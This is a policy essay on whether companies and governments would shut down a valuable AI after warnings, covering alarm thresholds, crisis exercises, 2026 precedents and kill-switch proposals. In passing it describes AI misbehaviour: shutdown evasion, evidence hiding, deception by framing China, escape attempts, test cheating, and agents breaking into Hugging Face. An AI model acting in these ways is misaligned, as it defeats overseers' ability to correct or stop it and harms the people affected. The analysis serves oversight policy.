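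Society has its own reason to worry about rivals, because customers might move to an equally dangerous AI. If 80% of the danger moved with them, the shutdown would prevent only a fifth of it, and society's threshold would rise from 0.13% to 0.65%. Hale quotes a blunt version of this argument against a British kill switch, that the country would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". A stop that covered every company would largely solve both problems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries.

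Dependence on the AI may matter more than lost revenue. If hospitals, banks or armies relied on the system so heavily that a week without it caused $50 billion of damage, society's threshold would rise to about 5%. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. Such plans make a shutdown easier to justify, because a hospital that can switch to another model or to paper records loses less. Without them, a warning that would justify a shutdown today might not justify one in a few years, when dependence has grown.

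### False alarms and short pauses

People will usually learn of a danger through an alarm that could be wrong. Suppose there is a real danger in one week out of 10,000, and a monitor detects it 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm in 1% of safe weeks. After an alarm, the probability of real danger is

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.9%.

There would be about 111 false alarms for every real one, so each alarm would have about a 0.9% chance of being real. Society's threshold is 0.13%, so it should still shut the AI down for a week at every alarm. It would spend about $147 billion on shutdowns for each $1 trillion catastrophe it prevented. A company with a threshold of 13% would ignore every alarm. Even staff who accepted society's threshold might find it hard to shut the AI down again after fifty false alarms.

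A shorter pause makes the decision much easier. Pausing for an hour costs about $8 million in revenue. If that is long enough to check the alarm, society should pause when the chance of danger is above 0.0008%, and the company when it is above 0.08%. The 0.9% chance of danger is above both thresholds, so the company and society now agree on pausing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule uses this idea, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep going. Pausing one training run or test is also far cheaper than switching off a product.

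However, a quick check helps only if people can find the truth quickly. A misaligned AI might have hidden the evidence. Staff would then have to choose between restarting a system they didn't understand and keeping it off for much longer.

### Officials in simulated crises

A government would have to make this decision without knowing any of the probabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 players were seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former government staff and 33 analysts. They acted as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security, and had two hours to decide what to recommend.

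At first, they faced a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

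The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. A rogue AI that only needed to survive could therefore gain a lot by making an attack look Chinese, even if the deception lasted just a few days.

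The players didn't know who was responsible, so they looked for steps that would help in any case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Because they also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they favoured more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

The players' larger problem was not knowing how to carry out a shutdown. Players in all four runs wanted to switch off infected machines but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They lacked a list of the most vulnerable systems, needed the cooperation of the companies that made and ran them, and wanted estimates of the harm a shutdown would cause. In every run, some players also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, which would be a reason to keep powerful systems running.

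These discussions are weak evidence about a valuable AI, because the rogue agents had no customers and no participant stood to lose money or votes. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer test. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis over FlowGPT, an imaginary AI model that their own government had funded and that criminals were using for cyberattacks. To act against its developer, the ministers would have had to admit a failure of oversight and damage a national asset.

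The officials had no independent way to measure the danger, so they relied on the developer's assessment of its own product. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds for a crisis in advance. Later in the exercise, another developer released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer. FlowGPT was a tool for criminals rather than a misaligned AI, but officials would face the same conflict of interest with either.

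### Decisions to stop something valuable

Real decisions are better evidence of what people do when they have something to lose, although none of the following cases involved an AI trying to prevent its own shutdown.

The closest precedent is an order that the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026. The company had released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected partners. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order forced the company to cut off every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

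The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable's safeguards and have it find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one example of exploiting one. If Anthropic is right, the order was a false alarm. The government's letter gave no details, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote that work with Anthropic to address the risks had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Either way, officials acted on limited evidence to stop a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

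Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable off the market. His resistance fits the prediction that a company will have a higher threshold for shutdown than a government, though Anthropic also disputed the evidence.

The order was much cheaper than a general shutdown would be. Fable had been out for only three days, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Stopping all the company's sales for 19 days would have cost it about $2.4 billion at the second quarter's rate, so the true loss was probably far smaller. The order also limited only who could use the models, whereas a misaligned AI could do harm on its developer's own machines without any customers.

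Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). That would have reduced the advantage a rival gained from the restrictions on Anthropic. But AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes an immediate backlash in Europe, where politicians from several parties called for the continent to have its own AI. A shutdown order from one country may therefore encourage others to build systems that the first country can't shut down.

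Two months later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused a central part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it improved monitoring and security. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that work on customer products continued. The company therefore gave up research time rather than current sales.

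According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on-call staff investigated an alert in June about agents in a hacking test and advised that stopping the test was not required. Two weeks later, agents in such tests broke into Hugging Face. The test had no paying customers, so lost sales cannot explain the decision. People may fail to use a shutdown option simply because they don't recognise what is happening.

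Holding a product back is easier than withdrawing it, so Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is a good precedent for cautious release but a poor one for shutdown. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, an earlier model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. Those organisations could still use it, and no ordinary customer had come to rely on it.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to withdraw a model. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, including some who had become emotionally attached to it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Since OpenAI had removed the model to simplify its product, not because of an emergency, it had little reason to resist the protests. A misaligned AI could still learn from the case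 that loyal users offer some protection against shutdown.

Owners sometimes stop a valuable service before any harm occurs. In October 2026, word leaked of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Conditions for acting early were unusually good, since a break-in would have hurt the owners themselves, and they could expect to reopen soon because programmers were releasing fixes. The owners of a misaligned AI might not be able to count on a quick fix.

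Even an owner who bears the whole loss can be slow to shut a system down. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an emergency. While the system kept trading, the staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the machines where it worked correctly. The case closely resembles a sudden AI emergency in its speed and confusion, but Knight's software was not deceiving anyone.

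The Boeing 737 MAX is a better guide to how regulators treat a valuable product after a warning. A crash in Indonesia killed 189 people in October 2018. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most other major regulators. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

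Regulators thus grounded a very profitable aircraft for a long time, but only after a second disaster. They could recover from being wrong once, which people facing a critical try could not. Each country could also protect its own airspace by grounding the aircraft, whereas banning an AI might not protect a country from copies running elsewhere.

### Would a warning shot bring action?

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to superintelligence development, argues against counting on warning shots to make people act. AIs have already lied to their developers, cheated on tests and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and these incidents were mostly met with little concern. Like Gwern, the essay predicts that people will get used to incidents that are each only slightly worse than the last.

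Its main historical example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts already worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Afterwards, scientists could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, and a ban on the riskiest work would have affected few researchers. Yet such research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. A disaster might also increase support for developing AI. If a terrorist used AI to design a disease, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against the next one.

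The essay accepts that a small disaster could also produce a harsh response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government had prepared for such a ban.

titotal's more hopeful view, that a series of increasingly serious attacks would convince people, has had one small test since then. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Safety experts signed a public letter asking countries to coordinate the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's pause followed in August. That is a much stronger response than a shrug, and to an incident that injured nobody.

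The evidence is less clear than the sequence suggests. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI also had another reason to slow down, because it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had a critical level of hacking ability. The break-in also stirred debate about how far AI agents can act on their own, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

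Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted on 23 November that none of three current proposals from California and Congress had become law. The fastest actions of 2026 instead relied on existing powers and rules. The government used export controls to stop Fable, and OpenAI followed its own safety framework when it slowed down Astra. A warning shot therefore seems likely to produce whatever response people have already prepared, which is a reason to write the rules beforehand.

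Much of the response so far has also involved using more AI. OpenAI's new AI monitors need roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor, and the company expects models to do most security work soon. Using AI this way may well make OpenAI's systems safer, but it would make some of them harder to switch off.

### Who has promised to stop, and who can order it?

A company that commits in advance to pausing a dangerous model makes the decision before it has sales to lose. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will pause development of a model with critical hacking ability until it has suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out such an ability in Astra. The framework then required OpenAI to slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows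 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on a danger it could not rule out, which implies a low threshold, and it did so with a model it expected to sell.

OpenAI still controlled every stage under the commitment. It wrote the rule, tested the model and let some Astra training continue under stricter security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, and the company then decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Other companies' promises have the same weakness. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves.

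Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a shared scale for emergencies in which someone gets around a model's safeguards. It would score how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale could shorten the kind of debates that delayed the European officials. However, it measures misuse by people, so it would not help anyone decide when to stop an AI acting on its own.

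*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would require the company's models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that followed the code would be easier to stop, but the code does not oblige Microsoft to stop it. The code is also least reliable against a misaligned AI, which may not have learned to follow it.

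The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would also give the Department of Homeland Security authority to order a shutdown in certain emergencies. In Europe, the AI Act already allows the European Commission to call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That would take the model off the European market but could leave it running elsewhere.

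Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and says the June order did not meet that standard. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that current proposals leave unclear who would give a shutdown order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. If the power is vague, officials could hesitate in a real emergency or use it when there isn't one.

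For now, the developer usually has the first chance to act, but it can be unclear who at the company has the authority. OpenAI's technical report says that the company is still clarifying who can decide to pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve its return. The US government can act within hours, as it did in June, but export controls give it no obvious power over an AI used only by Americans within the United States. No single authority could order copies running in several countries to be shut down.

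Practice at shutting down a valuable AI is even rarer than the authority to do it. The RAND players rehearsed discussing a shutdown but not carrying one out. Anthropic's sudden suspension of Fable was in effect an unplanned drill for cutting off customers. Feldgoise and colleagues point to refineries and chemical plants, where emergency systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Because the systems act automatically, nobody at the plant has to weigh the lost revenue at that moment.

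AI developers can't measure misalignment as clearly as engineers can measure pressure. If an automatic shutdown switch responded to a less reliable signal, an attacker could trigger it deliberately to cut off a hospital or an army from the AI. Regular shutdown drills would be useful even without an automatic switch. Staff would learn who can order a shutdown and how long it takes, and customers who had practised working without the AI for an hour would lose less in a real shutdown.
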